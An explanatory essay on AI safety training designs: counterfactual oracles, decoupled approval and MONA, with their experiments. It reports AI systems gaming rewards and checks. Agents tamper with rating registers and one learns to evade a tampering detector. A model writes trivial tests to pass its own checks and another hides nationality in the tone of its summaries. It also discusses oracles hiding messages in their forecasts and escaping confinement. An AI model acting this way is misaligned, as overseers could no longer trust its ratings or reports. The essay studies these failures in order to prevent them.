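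The alternative is to ask for a forecast that stays true after publication. As Heitzig recounts, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed in 1954 that such forecasts exist under suitable conditions, using a theorem about continuous functions. But there may be several. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that forecast true, though 0.8 is unstable, so the oracle's choice among them affects her chance of success.

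Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. Let f(C) be the probability that results from announcing the set C, and f(∅) the probability if the oracle declines to answer. The oracle reports the smallest set C for which

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The set then contains exactly the values that some reading of the answer would bring about. A standard theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists.

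In the bank example, an oracle that may report only intervals would answer 5% to 10%, provided that depositors never react more extremely to a range than to the figures within it. The interval has to include 10%, the result of silence. Announcing 10% leads to 5%, and so does announcing 5%. If silence would lead to 25%, the answer becomes 25% to 90%, and announcing that range would still cause a run. Heitzig accepts this because the proposal aims to remove the oracle's choice, not its influence.

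Designers still have some choice over the set. With a baseline of 0.4 in the startup example, the smallest set includes 0.1 but leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, while Heitzig's second rule covers everything from 0.1 to 0.9. It is also unclear how an oracle would learn the effects of announcements it never makes, since an outcome follows only the actual report.

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme, which aims to build predictors without goals of their own, has used both approaches. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking the system questions as if its output would be deleted at once, while a second copy judges whether the answer is safe to reveal. It warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, any probability might appear valid. In the programme's later design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson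 and colleagues, 2026), the predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. Separate code then chooses among the self-confirming forecasts using written rules that people can audit. For the bank, such a rule could select 5% because it does less harm. Whoever writes the rules still steers the outcome, but does so openly, and training never rewards the predictor for steering it.

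*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes that forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by making their forecasts conditional. A forecast of the bank's chance of failure could give one figure for 5% withdrawals and another for 90%. If publication affects the bank only through withdrawals, both figures can stay correct whatever depositors do, although only one can be checked against what happens.

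### When other forecasts remain in view

When one oracle's answer is erased, people can still read other forecasts. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle to predict what share of a bank's depositors will withdraw, and each firm independently draws at random whether to erase its oracle's answer. Both oracles start by answering 10%. When firm A's answer is erased, firm B's is almost always public, so depositors read the 10% forecast, and 5% of them withdraw. Oracle A learns to answer 5%, and so does oracle B. If both had started at 30%, they would have learned to answer 90%. The two oracles can settle only on forecasts that come true when depositors read them, which are the same forecasts that would earn an ordinary predictor a perfect score.

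Rubi and Johannes give an example in which OpenAI and DeepMind each use an oracle to forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer but expects people to see the other's. The only stable outcome is a self-confirming prediction, even if neither oracle has a motive to manipulate anyone.

One remedy is to use a shared draw that erases all the forecasts together. Both oracles in the example would then learn to answer 10%. Rival firms would have to agree to this, and it would not cover forecasts from human analysts. Bengio and colleagues likewise limit their safety argument to a single predictor and leave interactions between several to future work.

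The same problem can arise inside one firm. If staff ask a second oracle after an erasure, the first will learn to predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would comply, because they will want every question answered and will probably keep asking the same one, perhaps in different words. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the design, a reader suggested training the oracle to assume that all its future answers would be erased too. The reply was that n erasures in a row have a probability of only εⁿ and would leave a very frustrated user, whose behaviour would then shape every answer. With ε at 1%, the probability of three in a row is one in a million.

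Rubi and Johannes consider more drastic counterfactuals. If the oracle predicts a world in which it does not exist, people in that world may build another one. If it predicts a world in which oracles are impossible, the loop disappears, but that world may be too unlike ours to be useful, and nobody knows how to generate training cases from it. They also suggest replacing the oracle in the imagined world with a simpler one that gives fixed answers. The oracle's answer then depends heavily on the replacement's. In the bank example, the oracle would answer 5% if the replacement always announced 10%, and 90% if it always announced 50%.

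### Answers chosen as evidence

Another objection applies even if no forecast is published. In the *Oracle paper* discussion, a reader imagines answers that would make the release of every later oracle more likely. An oracle might reason that if it gives such an answer, similar oracles before it probably did the same, and one of them may already be free and about to release the current one just before shutdown. Giving the answer would raise the oracle's estimate of that chance, even though it can't change the past. An oracle that treats such evidence as a reason to act therefore has a motive to give the answer.

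Oracles that reason this way might trade with each other. Each could use the last digits of its forecast to hide instructions for building a system that would later reward the other, while losing almost no accuracy. This assumes a very capable oracle that knows a good deal about its counterparts.

The usual reply is to build an oracle that follows causal decision theory, which ranks options only by what they cause. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce such an oracle by default, because the outcomes in the training data do not depend on the predictions. They concede that a clever system that did not follow causal decision theory would behave the same way on that data, then behave differently later when it had something to gain.

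### The design as supervised learning

Wei Dai argued in 2019, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, that this setup is a form of supervised learning, in which a system predicts a label and training reduces the distance between the prediction and the label. An erasure selects an episode for training, and the system learns nothing from episodes without one. The essential requirement is that the system's output cannot affect the label. People may read the question while they produce the label, as long as they do not see the system's answer.

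Old data meet this requirement automatically, since a new system's forecasts cannot have influenced past events. But Rubi and Johannes point out that a system that predicts the future including the effects of its own answer would score the same on old data as one that leaves those effects out. Erased episodes can distinguish the two. In the bank example, a system that answers 90% in such an episode gets a squared error of 6,400. Learning this way is slow. With ε at 1%, a thousand scored forecasts require about 100,000 questions, and a forecast of next year's profit takes a year to score.

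In a comment on Wei Dai's post, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that the scoring takes place in a physical machine that a capable system might be able to interfere with. Wei Dai answered that the risk seemed much smaller if the answer sat in a memory buffer until a simple program compared it with the label. Christiano added that gradient descent, the usual method of training, would not favour such interference, and that the worry belongs to the separate question of what the trained system pursues. Wei Dai later became less confident, because a system that really tried to reduce the distance between answer and label could do so by breaking out and changing the label. Training would need to produce what Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that behaves as if it had no influence on the label even when it does.

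An oracle might also try to escape before the draw. The reward argument compares possible answers, assuming that the confinement holds and shutdown is immediate. It also does not cover a system that plans across many questions. A reader of *Oracle paper* asked why an oracle would not give the manipulative answer every time, knowing that somebody would eventually read it. The reply was that the reward is episodic, and the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so later events cannot add to the reward.

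Even if the reward depends only on the current episode, a trained system might still care about later ones. One commenter on Wei Dai's post described a training method that keeps a model unchanged after each success and replaces it with a random one after each failure. Each update depends on only one episode, yet in the long run the method favours models whose behaviour helps them succeed in future episodes. Christiano replied that commonly used algorithms mostly do converge on maximising reward within the episode. Rubi and Johannes think this short-sightedness may well be the default, but they know of no way to guarantee it or test for it. A system that cared about its total accuracy could distort its answers to attract easy questions, even if every answer concerned an imaginary world. They compare such a system to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman and answers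 to impress friends.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, gives a version with no reward or utility function. A predictor reads a history h of past observations and predicts the next one, y. Whenever the system erases a prediction, it adds a marker, e, to the history. The predictor always answers as if e came next. For any two predictions p and p′, the design requires

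P(y | h, e, p) = P(y | h, e, p′),

so an erased prediction tells us nothing about what follows. Operators can also run the predictor without e and compare the results. For the bank, that would give 10% with the marker and 5% or 90% without it, and the gap warns them that the forecast could move people.

### From predictions to ratings

Armstrong extends the idea to systems that act. The designers list the routes by which an action must not earn its score, and the system evaluates each action as if those routes were in the state that some default action would have left them in. If a is the action, d the default and b the state of the forbidden routes, the system maximizes

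Σ P(b | d) × E[S | b, a],

where the sum runs over all possible states b and S is the score.

For the assistant with the tax return, suppose the default is to do nothing and the forbidden route is the rating software. Tampering then scores 0.1 instead of 5.1, because doing nothing leaves the software intact. Self-praise still scores 4.1 because it works through the owner's opinions, unless the designers also listed that route as forbidden. The calculation also fails if tampering always succeeds, because the system must then estimate a score for an impossible situation in which it has tampered and the software is intact.

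The forecasting version works because the output is completely hidden. A bank can count withdrawals without anyone having seen the forecast, but an overseer has to see an action, or a description of it, to rate it. The person who produces the label therefore sees the output, which Wei Dai's version rules out. Random selection and withholding the action still carry over. Together they prevent the action's execution from influencing the rating, but a misleading description can still raise it.

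Developers could restore independence by showing the reviewer the situation without the system's proposal and asking what they would do. Training would then compare the proposal with the reviewer's choice. Wei Dai interprets counterfactual oversight this way, as a prediction of what a person would have told the system to do. The drawback is that the system learns to imitate the reviewer. A reviewer who would never have found a legitimate tax deduction might recognize one in the system's draft, but imitation gives the system no credit for finding it. Wei Dai also worries that an imperfect imitation of a person might resemble a human-like agent with non-human values.

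Ratings also lack the later correction that forecasts receive. If an oracle wrongly predicts 30%, the count of withdrawals shows the error. The polished but faulty tax return keeps its 0.9 rating unless the owner notices the missing income. The developers could instead score the return by whether the tax office accepts it, but somebody would have to file it first. The action would then be carried out before it was scored, so it could influence its own score.

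## Decoupled approval, which rates one action and carries out another

Decoupled approval, the training method that Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on the fact that an overseer can rate an action without the system carrying it out. At each step, the system draws two actions from its policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. It carries out one, the taken action, and submits the other, the query action, for rating. Training uses only the rating of the query action.

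If the action the agent takes tampers with the rating software, it raises the score of the action the overseer is rating, which is often a different one. When Kumar and colleagues announced the work, they called the method closely related to approval-directed agents and counterfactual oracles.

### Why the method needs an assumption about corruption

The idea of decoupling comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They took the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each state of the world carries a reward, and added a corruption function that turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading of 1. The true reward there is small, but the corruption function for that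 state turns every true reward into 1.

Without some limit on what corruption can look like, no agent can learn the true rewards. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best agent that knew the facts in advance. They prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret possible for any agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r but the corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. An agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. For example, if the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for cakes may be the false one.

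Even when at most two of n risky states are corrupt, an ordinary agent that does its best to infer the true rewards can still lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step, close to the maximum. This happens because the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence from elsewhere to expose a "self-aggrandising" state, one whose observed reward far exceeds its true reward.

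In decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can observe the reward of one state from another. For example, someone in the laboratory could evaluate a recording of a robot in the shower. If at most q states give corrupt readings, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, since most of those readings will be correct. If only one state is corrupt, three observing states are enough. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state.

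This result suits faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is, not on which state it asks about. Everitt and colleagues expect handling systematic misjudgement by the human evaluator to need different assumptions.

### Two draws from the same policy

Uesato and colleagues ask about a different action in the current state instead of a different state. They use a model of corrupt feedback from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The agent, in state s, takes action a and submits query k. The overseer's true feedback is δ(s, k), which here means the approval of action k. Meanwhile a moves the world to a new state s′, and the agent observes

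d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)),

where c is the corruption function. The designers judge the agent by a true reward that it need never observe.

Uesato and colleagues give two versions of the method. The simpler one, decoupled approval policy gradients or DA-PG, runs as follows.

1. Set the policy's parameters θ to zero.
2. Repeat the remaining lines until training ends.
3. Observe the current state s.
4. Draw a taken action a and a query action k independently from the current policy π.
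5. Carry out a, which moves the world to s′, and receive the observed rating d̃ of k.
6. Add α × d̃ × ∇ log π(k | s) to θ.

The number α scales the update. The gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to change θ to make k more likely. Statisticians call this gradient the score function, a term unrelated to the overseer's score. A higher rating moves the policy further toward k. If line 4 used a single draw for both a and k, the procedure would be ordinary approval training.

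The guarantee assumes additive, query-independent corruption, which means that

c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′).

The amount added, c(s′), may depend on the state that the taken action leads to, but not on the query. Leaving out α, the expected update is then

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The second term can be written as a product because s′ depends on a, and the system drew a and k independently. Its last factor is zero, since

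E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all actions k. In words, the probabilities of all the actions always add up to one, so a bonus that lifts every rating equally pushes the policy in directions that cancel out on average. The corruption term vanishes however large the bonus is, and the expected update is the same as with uncorrupted ratings. In ordinary approval training the two factors depend on the same action, so the expectation doesn't split into a product and training strengthens whichever actions bring large bonuses.

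The system may take and query the same action by chance. With four equally likely actions this happens a quarter of the time, and once one action has a probability of 0.9 it happens at least 81% of the time. A tampering action therefore sometimes inflates its own rating. But the chance that the system is tampering is the same whichever action it queries, so tampering gains no advantage over other actions. This protection comes from drawing the two actions independently and doesn't require them to differ.

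Approval also doesn't have to reflect the corruption. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, calls this a fairly weak demand on the overseer. If an assistant proposes to rewrite the file that stores its ratings, the overseer only has to see that this doesn't help with the assistant's job, not that it would also corrupt the ratings.

The proof concerns the average update. To show that training also ends at the policy with the highest approval, Uesato and colleagues need a further condition on how approval varies with the parameters. Neural networks generally do not meet this condition.

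### The four actions again

Suppose the assistant with the tax return starts by choosing each of its four actions a quarter of the time. Tampering adds 5 to the next score, so it raises the average score of every queried action by 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. Self-praise adds 4 only when the assistant both takes it and queries it, so it raises the average score for self-praise alone by 4 × 0.25 = 1.

| Query action | Quick rating | Expected score, ordinary approval | Expected score, decoupled approval |
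|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.95 |
| Polished but faulty work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.15 |
| Tampering | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.35 |
| Self-praise | 0.1 | 4.1 | 2.35 |

Tampering falls from first place to last. Without self-praise as an option, polished work would rank first, because the method reproduces the owner's quick ratings, including the mistaken one.

Self-praise breaks the assumption because the amount it adds depends on the query. If the assistant chooses self-praise with probability q, it scores 0.1 + 4q before the common shift, and it overtakes polished work once q exceeds 0.2. It is already ahead at the start of training, when the assistant chooses each action with equal probability. Training then makes self-praise more common, which raises its score toward 4.1.

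A starting q just below 0.2 is still too high. If q is 0.19 and the other three actions share the rest equally, self-praise scores 0.86 against an average of 0.62, so the next updates still tend to make it more common. If q is 0.1, it scores 0.5 against an average of 0.56 and begins to die out. An assistant that seldom praises itself at the start of training may therefore be safe, but one that already does so often may get worse.

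Uesato and colleagues concede that self-aggrandizing actions make their assumption too strong for many real settings. They suspect a weaker guarantee might hold as long as the system rarely selects such actions, which fits these figures, but they leave the proof to future work.

Forbidding the assistant from taking the action it queries would prevent self-praise from ever earning its bonus, but tampering would no longer raise all scores equally. Suppose the assistant chooses honest work 60% of the time, polished work 20%, and tampering and self-praise 10% each. When it queries honest work, it must take one of the other three actions. Tampering makes up a quarter of those choices, which adds 1.25 to honest work's average score. When it queries polished work, tampering makes up only an eighth of the remaining choices, which adds 0.625. The rule would therefore favour whatever the assistant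 already did most. It would also force the assistant to do something else every time it asked about its best action.

Rating each proposal before it is carried out would keep self-praise at 0.1. Decoupled approval is attractive because the system doesn't have to wait for a rating before it acts.

### A hidden link between the two draws

The second version, DA-QL, adapts Q-learning, in which the system keeps an estimate of each action's rating and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. After each rating, it moves the estimate for the query action partway toward that rating. Drawing the two actions separately is not enough in this version.

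Uesato and colleagues show why with two actions. The overseer's approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for the corrupting action, but taking the corrupting action adds 10 to any rating given at that step. While the corrupting action has the higher estimate, the system usually takes and queries it, so most ratings of that action include the extra 10. While the good action has the higher estimate, the system usually takes and queries that one, so most of its ratings don't include the 10. At any single step, the bonus is equally likely whichever action is queried, but over the whole run more of the inflated ratings go to the corrupting action, because the changing policy affects both which action is taken and which is queried.

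The remedy is importance correction, which makes the update larger when the query was less likely. In 100 runs from random starting estimates, DA-QL with the correction favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. Without the correction it did so in 15% of runs, and ordinary approval with Q-learning did so in none. DA-PG, which needs no correction, succeeded in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, the starting estimates were so unfavourable that the system hardly ever tried the good action.

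### Experiments with ratings stored in movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulation platform that stores feedback in registers inside the simulated world, where the agent can tamper with them. In an ordinary simulation, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the world can touch. REALab's main kind of register consists of two blocks, a base and an offset, whose distance along one axis represents a number. The agent can push, carry or throw them like any other object. Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, because the following rating puts the block back in place. Moving the base block corrupts every later reading, because REALab keeps placing the offset block relative to where the base used to stand.

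Uesato and colleagues ran their main test on a task called Unlock Door. The agent starts in a large room with small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens the door to another room, which holds a large apple worth 10. The episode ends when the agent collects the large apple, so the agent does best to gather the small ones first.

A neural network stood in for the overseer. The researchers had trained it to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring, using a version of the task in which rewards could not be tampered with. Its approval of an action was the estimate for that action minus the average estimate over all actions, and it was not designed to penalize tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the rating the agent observed ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

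| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without importance correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Untouchable rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

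The standard agent ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them around. Myopic training on ordinary approval removed most of the tampering. Adding decoupling to the policy gradient method reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as an agent that has nothing to gain from the registers and presumably disturbs them by accident.

The figures are averages of only two training runs with different random seeds, each measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds, except for the standard agents, so the fall from 18% to 6% is probably real. Returns varied by up to 1 point, so we can't conclude anything from the difference between 13.4 and 13.7. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah suggests that the 12% for DA-QL could be noise. Uesato and colleagues suspect that neural networks weaken the importance correction, but did not test this.

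The paper acknowledges that REALab does not satisfy the assumption of additive, query-independent corruption, so the method worked somewhat beyond the conditions of the proof. The paper also reports tests in 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. DA-PG earned at least 80% of the simulated overseer's own return in every world, while ordinary approval reached that level in 35%.

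A second apple task, Seek-Avoid, showed no clear benefit from decoupling. Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered in 1% of episodes, and the decoupled agents in 1% or 3%. In the policy gradient version, ordinary approval also had a slightly higher return, 14.4 against 13.7. For this task the researchers had trained the simulated overseer to avoid tampering. When they used one that ignored tampering, as in Unlock Door, both the overseer and the agents trained on its ratings tampered often. Decoupling stops an action from inflating its own rating, but it can't help if the overseer's uncorrupted ratings favor an action that disturbs the registers.

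The tampering detector shows the danger of relying on penalties alone. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on labelled examples of tampering, subtracted a penalty from the reward when the network flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode when the estimated probability of tampering passed 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering when applied to an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The researchers recommend combining detectors with decoupling, so that the penalty discourages the tampering that the detector catches and decoupling keeps training from rewarding the rest.

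### No reward for corruption, but no immunity to it

If its assumption holds, decoupled approval does not reward an agent for corrupting its ratings. But the corrupted ratings still enter training and can do harm.

Tampering adds noise to the ratings. While the assistant tampers a quarter of the time, a random quarter of its ratings get a bonus of 5, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The true gap between honest and polished work is only 0.2, so the assistant would need roughly 940 ratings of each before the gap reached two standard errors. With untampered ratings, one of each would be enough. The proof shows that the noise averages out, but not how many ratings this takes.

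Tampering may also change scores in ways other than adding a constant. Suppose the assistant edits the survey form so that every answer registers as the maximum, M. If the edit affects only the next rating and the assistant makes it on a share p of its steps, the average score for query k is (1 − p)δ(s, k) + pM. The actions keep their order, but the gaps between their scores shrink. If the edit is permanent, p becomes 1 and every action scores M, so the scores no longer distinguish better actions from worse ones. An edit that reversed the scale would produce an average of (1 − 2p)δ(s, k), which ranks the worst action first once p exceeds one half.

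A lasting shift is much less serious if it leaves the differences between ratings unchanged. In REALab, random movements often shifted a register for the rest of an episode. The decoupled agents could still learn, because the shift applied to every query. Agents that learned by imitation did worse, because they read a demonstrator's action from the register and the shift made them read the wrong one. Their returns fell to about half or a quarter of what they earned with feedback that could not be altered.

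REALab also resets the world after each episode. Shah points out that in many realistic cases nobody could reset the ratings after tampering. He thinks decoupling is probably adequate when each act of tampering does little harm, because training does not reinforce tampering that the agent tries at random. It doesn't help when even one act would do too much harm, such as rewriting the source code of the reward function, because an agent that learns from experience has to tamper before the lack of reward can affect its behavior. Shah adds that a much more capable system might reason about the consequences in advance, and then removing the incentive might prevent even the first attempt.

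### An assistant that reshapes its user

In Uesato and colleagues' opening example, the assistant could make its user easier to satisfy in two ways, but only one fits the assumption.

The user might become more generous and add half a point to every rating, whatever the assistant proposes. Decoupled approval handles this kind of corruption, which is additive and query-independent. The user might instead come to want things that are easy for the assistant to supply, which would raise the ratings of some actions and not others. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a user who becomes dependent on addictive games and whose preferences are then easier to predict and satisfy.

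Suppose the owner at first rates suggesting a game 0.2 and working on the tax return 0.7. Once the owner is hooked on games, the ratings become 0.9 and 0.4. If the owner is hooked for a share h of the time in which the assistant asks for ratings, the average rating is 0.2 + 0.7h for the game and 0.7 − 0.3h for the tax return. The game has the higher average once h exceeds one half. The more often the assistant suggests games, the larger h is likely to become.

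This is influence by history, and it can occur even when the assistant takes one action and queries another at the same step. Training doesn't reward the assistant for getting the owner hooked, because each update uses only the current rating. But when the owner's preferences change, whether by accident or because of something the assistant did earlier, training follows the new preferences. The formal model treats the change as corruption. Kumar and colleagues define the true reward by the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation, so the corruption function has to cover the whole difference between those preferences and what the user now reports, which plainly depends on the query.

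Everitt and colleagues, in their later analysis of reward tampering, examine a remedy that addresses this case more directly. The agent would pursue the objective that the user would have given it if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy all along. For the owner, that might mean the preferences they would have had if the assistant had only ever handled routine mail. The assistant would then gain nothing by getting the owner hooked, because the hypothetical owner never started playing. But the agent would have to predict how the owner's preferences form, and it might still have an incentive to learn more about them by unwelcome means, such as forceful interrogation.

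Decoupling also does not prevent influence by description. A misleading label such as "flexible saver fare" raises the rating of the query that contains it, whichever action the assistant carries out. If reading self-praise were enough to persuade the owner, self-praise would score 4.1 every time the assistant queried it, even if the assistant had never carried it out.

### Rating actions that nobody has seen carried out

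Under ordinary approval, the owner can see at least the immediate result of an action before rating it. Under decoupled approval, the assistant may book a direct flight while asking the owner to rate a route through Lisbon, so the owner has to imagine how that journey would have gone. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that having to predict changes that never take place may make approval harder to give. Watching an action lets it influence the rating, but also gives the overseer information. Without that information, honest errors such as the high mark for the faulty tax return may become more common.

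The experiments avoided the difficulty because the simulated overseer had already learned the task with access to the true rewards. It could also give feedback for about 100 million steps, far more than any person could rate. Uesato and colleagues note that other approval-based methods have learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those methods did not separate the action being rated from the action taken.

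Larger actions are easier to judge. A person would struggle to rate a command to one motor in a robot's arm but could say whether the robot should go to the kitchen. Larger actions also leave more room for tampering, because a single one can set off a long sequence of smaller steps. An agent might reach the rating software through one broad instruction even if it would never get there through a series of separately approved movements.

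The overseer must also decide how well they expect the agent to act afterwards. The simulated overseer valued each action by assuming that the best possible actions would follow. Such an overseer would approve a tight connection because a skilful assistant might manage it, even if the assistant in training would miss the flight. Uesato and colleagues say that approval should ideally reflect what the current agent will do next. The overseer would then have to keep revising their standards as the agent improved, and the researchers admit this may feel unnatural to a person.

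### The method and language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model with decoupled approval. The most similar method, *MONA* (2025), rewards agents for the expected future usefulness of their actions but doesn't sample a separate action to rate.

Recent work also uses "decoupled" in another sense. *DeepInnovator* (2026) trains a language model to improve research ideas, and uses one model to comment on a draft and another to score it. This keeps the trained model from earning reward by echoing the comments. The scoring model still rates the draft that the trained model wrote, so the query and the action taken are the same.

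Decoupling would help little in a chat, because the user has to read a reply to rate it. Even if a chatbot sent one reply and asked the user to rate another, flattery in the rated reply would earn just as high a rating. Decoupling is better suited to an agent that runs commands or edits files, because an overseer could judge one proposed command while the agent ran another. The agent would then gain nothing from running a command that raised all its ratings equally, though the overseer would have to judge many commands without seeing their results.

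The assumption also looks doubtful for the preference data used to train language models. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how a model can influence the training of its own reward model, which then reinforces an unwanted behaviour, such as promoting a brand. This requires no poisoned data, and the model need not be aware that it is being trained. A main cause is that the bias correlates with the quality of the replies. If the better-written replies also mention the brand, a rater who prefers good writing will reward the promotion too. Drawing the rated reply separately from the one the model sends would not cancel this advantage, because it belongs to particular replies.

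## Approval by foresight in language models

Under decoupled approval, the overseer often rates an action that the agent doesn't take. An overseer could also rate an action that is taken but deliberately ignore its results, even when they are easy to see. *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes training language models this way. The overseer rates each step by how useful they expect it to be for the rest of the task. Training then adjusts that step using only this rating and any immediate reward.

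The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which a system takes at least two steps to earn a high reward for something its designers would not want. For example, a student might persuade a teacher to let him set his own exam, then set an easy one. The first step may look harmless, and a long plan can lead to situations that the overseer doesn't understand. The DeepMind researchers wanted protection that would work even if the overseer never noticed the hack.

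### The objective and a two-step example

In situation sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where r is the reward for a single step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The expectation gives the action credit for everything it sets up. MONA replaces it with the overseer's forecast, f, and favours the action that maximizes

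r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + f(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The overseer may use any knowledge of how such tasks tend to go, but must not base f on the action's actual outcome.

Suppose the personal assistant's owner knows little about tax. The owner asks the assistant to write a checklist for a good tax return and then prepare the return, which the owner will score against the checklist. The checklist brings no immediate reward, so the assistant is rewarded for it only through the owner's forecast of how useful it will be. No step follows the return, so the assistant's only reward for preparing it is the score.

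| Checklist | Forecast for the checklist | Best score for the return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Thin | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

With γ = 1, ordinary training favours the thin checklist, because an easy second step more than makes up for a lower rating on the first. MONA compares only the first-step ratings, 0.8 and 0.6, and favours the full checklist. The assistant then prepares the best return it can and scores 0.7, so its total is lower but the owner gets a better return.

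The owner could also stop the hack under ordinary training by marking the thin checklist down by more than 0.3, the amount it adds to the later score. But the owner would have to know how much the assistant stands to gain. Under MONA, the owner only has to rate the thin checklist slightly lower than the other one. If the owner rates both checklists 0.8, the assistant has no reason under MONA to prefer either.

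*MONA* states the general result using causal influence diagrams, which trace how a decision can affect a reward. At each step, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control the present situation and all later situations and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present situation and the present step's rewards. The MONA agent is therefore not rewarded for arranging a favourable rating at a later step.

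This does not guarantee that a MONA agent avoids long hacks, because a first step can look good for unrelated reasons. The paper illustrates the role of luck using an agent that chooses between two paths. In the version David Lindner, one of the researchers, gave on Daniel Filan's podcast, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and then 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and collects 91 in total. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. The one-step agent does better only by accident, and a similar accident could start it on a harmful plan. The researchers think this is much less likely than an agent finding such a plan when training rewards it for doing so.

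### What the experiments found

The DeepMind researchers built three tasks that allowed a multi-step hack, and used the same ratings for both training methods. Any difference in results therefore came from whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model oversaw the first step, with instructions to rate the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code earned a score for the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Because Gemini could already solve such problems, the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer", which left room for improvement but may have affected what it learned.

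After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it wrote code that always returned the same value. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA scored lower on the tests they had written themselves but higher on good tests the researchers had held back.

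Filan asked why MONA would avoid trivial tests if they were just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner answered that the model had no initial tendency to write trivial tests and that training would not push it toward them. He also thought the overseer probably favoured thorough tests a little, despite its instructions. He thinks this fairly imitates a person who finds ten identical tests odd without knowing why, but his team did not test a reward for correctness alone. The result therefore depends partly on the overseer's slight preference for thorough tests.

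In the second task, the model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A fixed language model acted as overseer and penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time (accept if Welsh, reject if English) but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

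The model under ordinary training scored above 0.4 with almost no penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its reward fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. It seems to have passed the information through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. MONA reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The researchers ran each method five times.

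A further test tracked how the code developed by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini. At first, the copy could use them almost as well as the trained model, so the tone was influencing any reader. By the end, the copy earned only about half as much, because the trained model had learned to read its own hints.

The penalty may not have taught the model to hide nationality. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think Gemini was already reluctant to mention it. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a hidden code between two steps, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes it.

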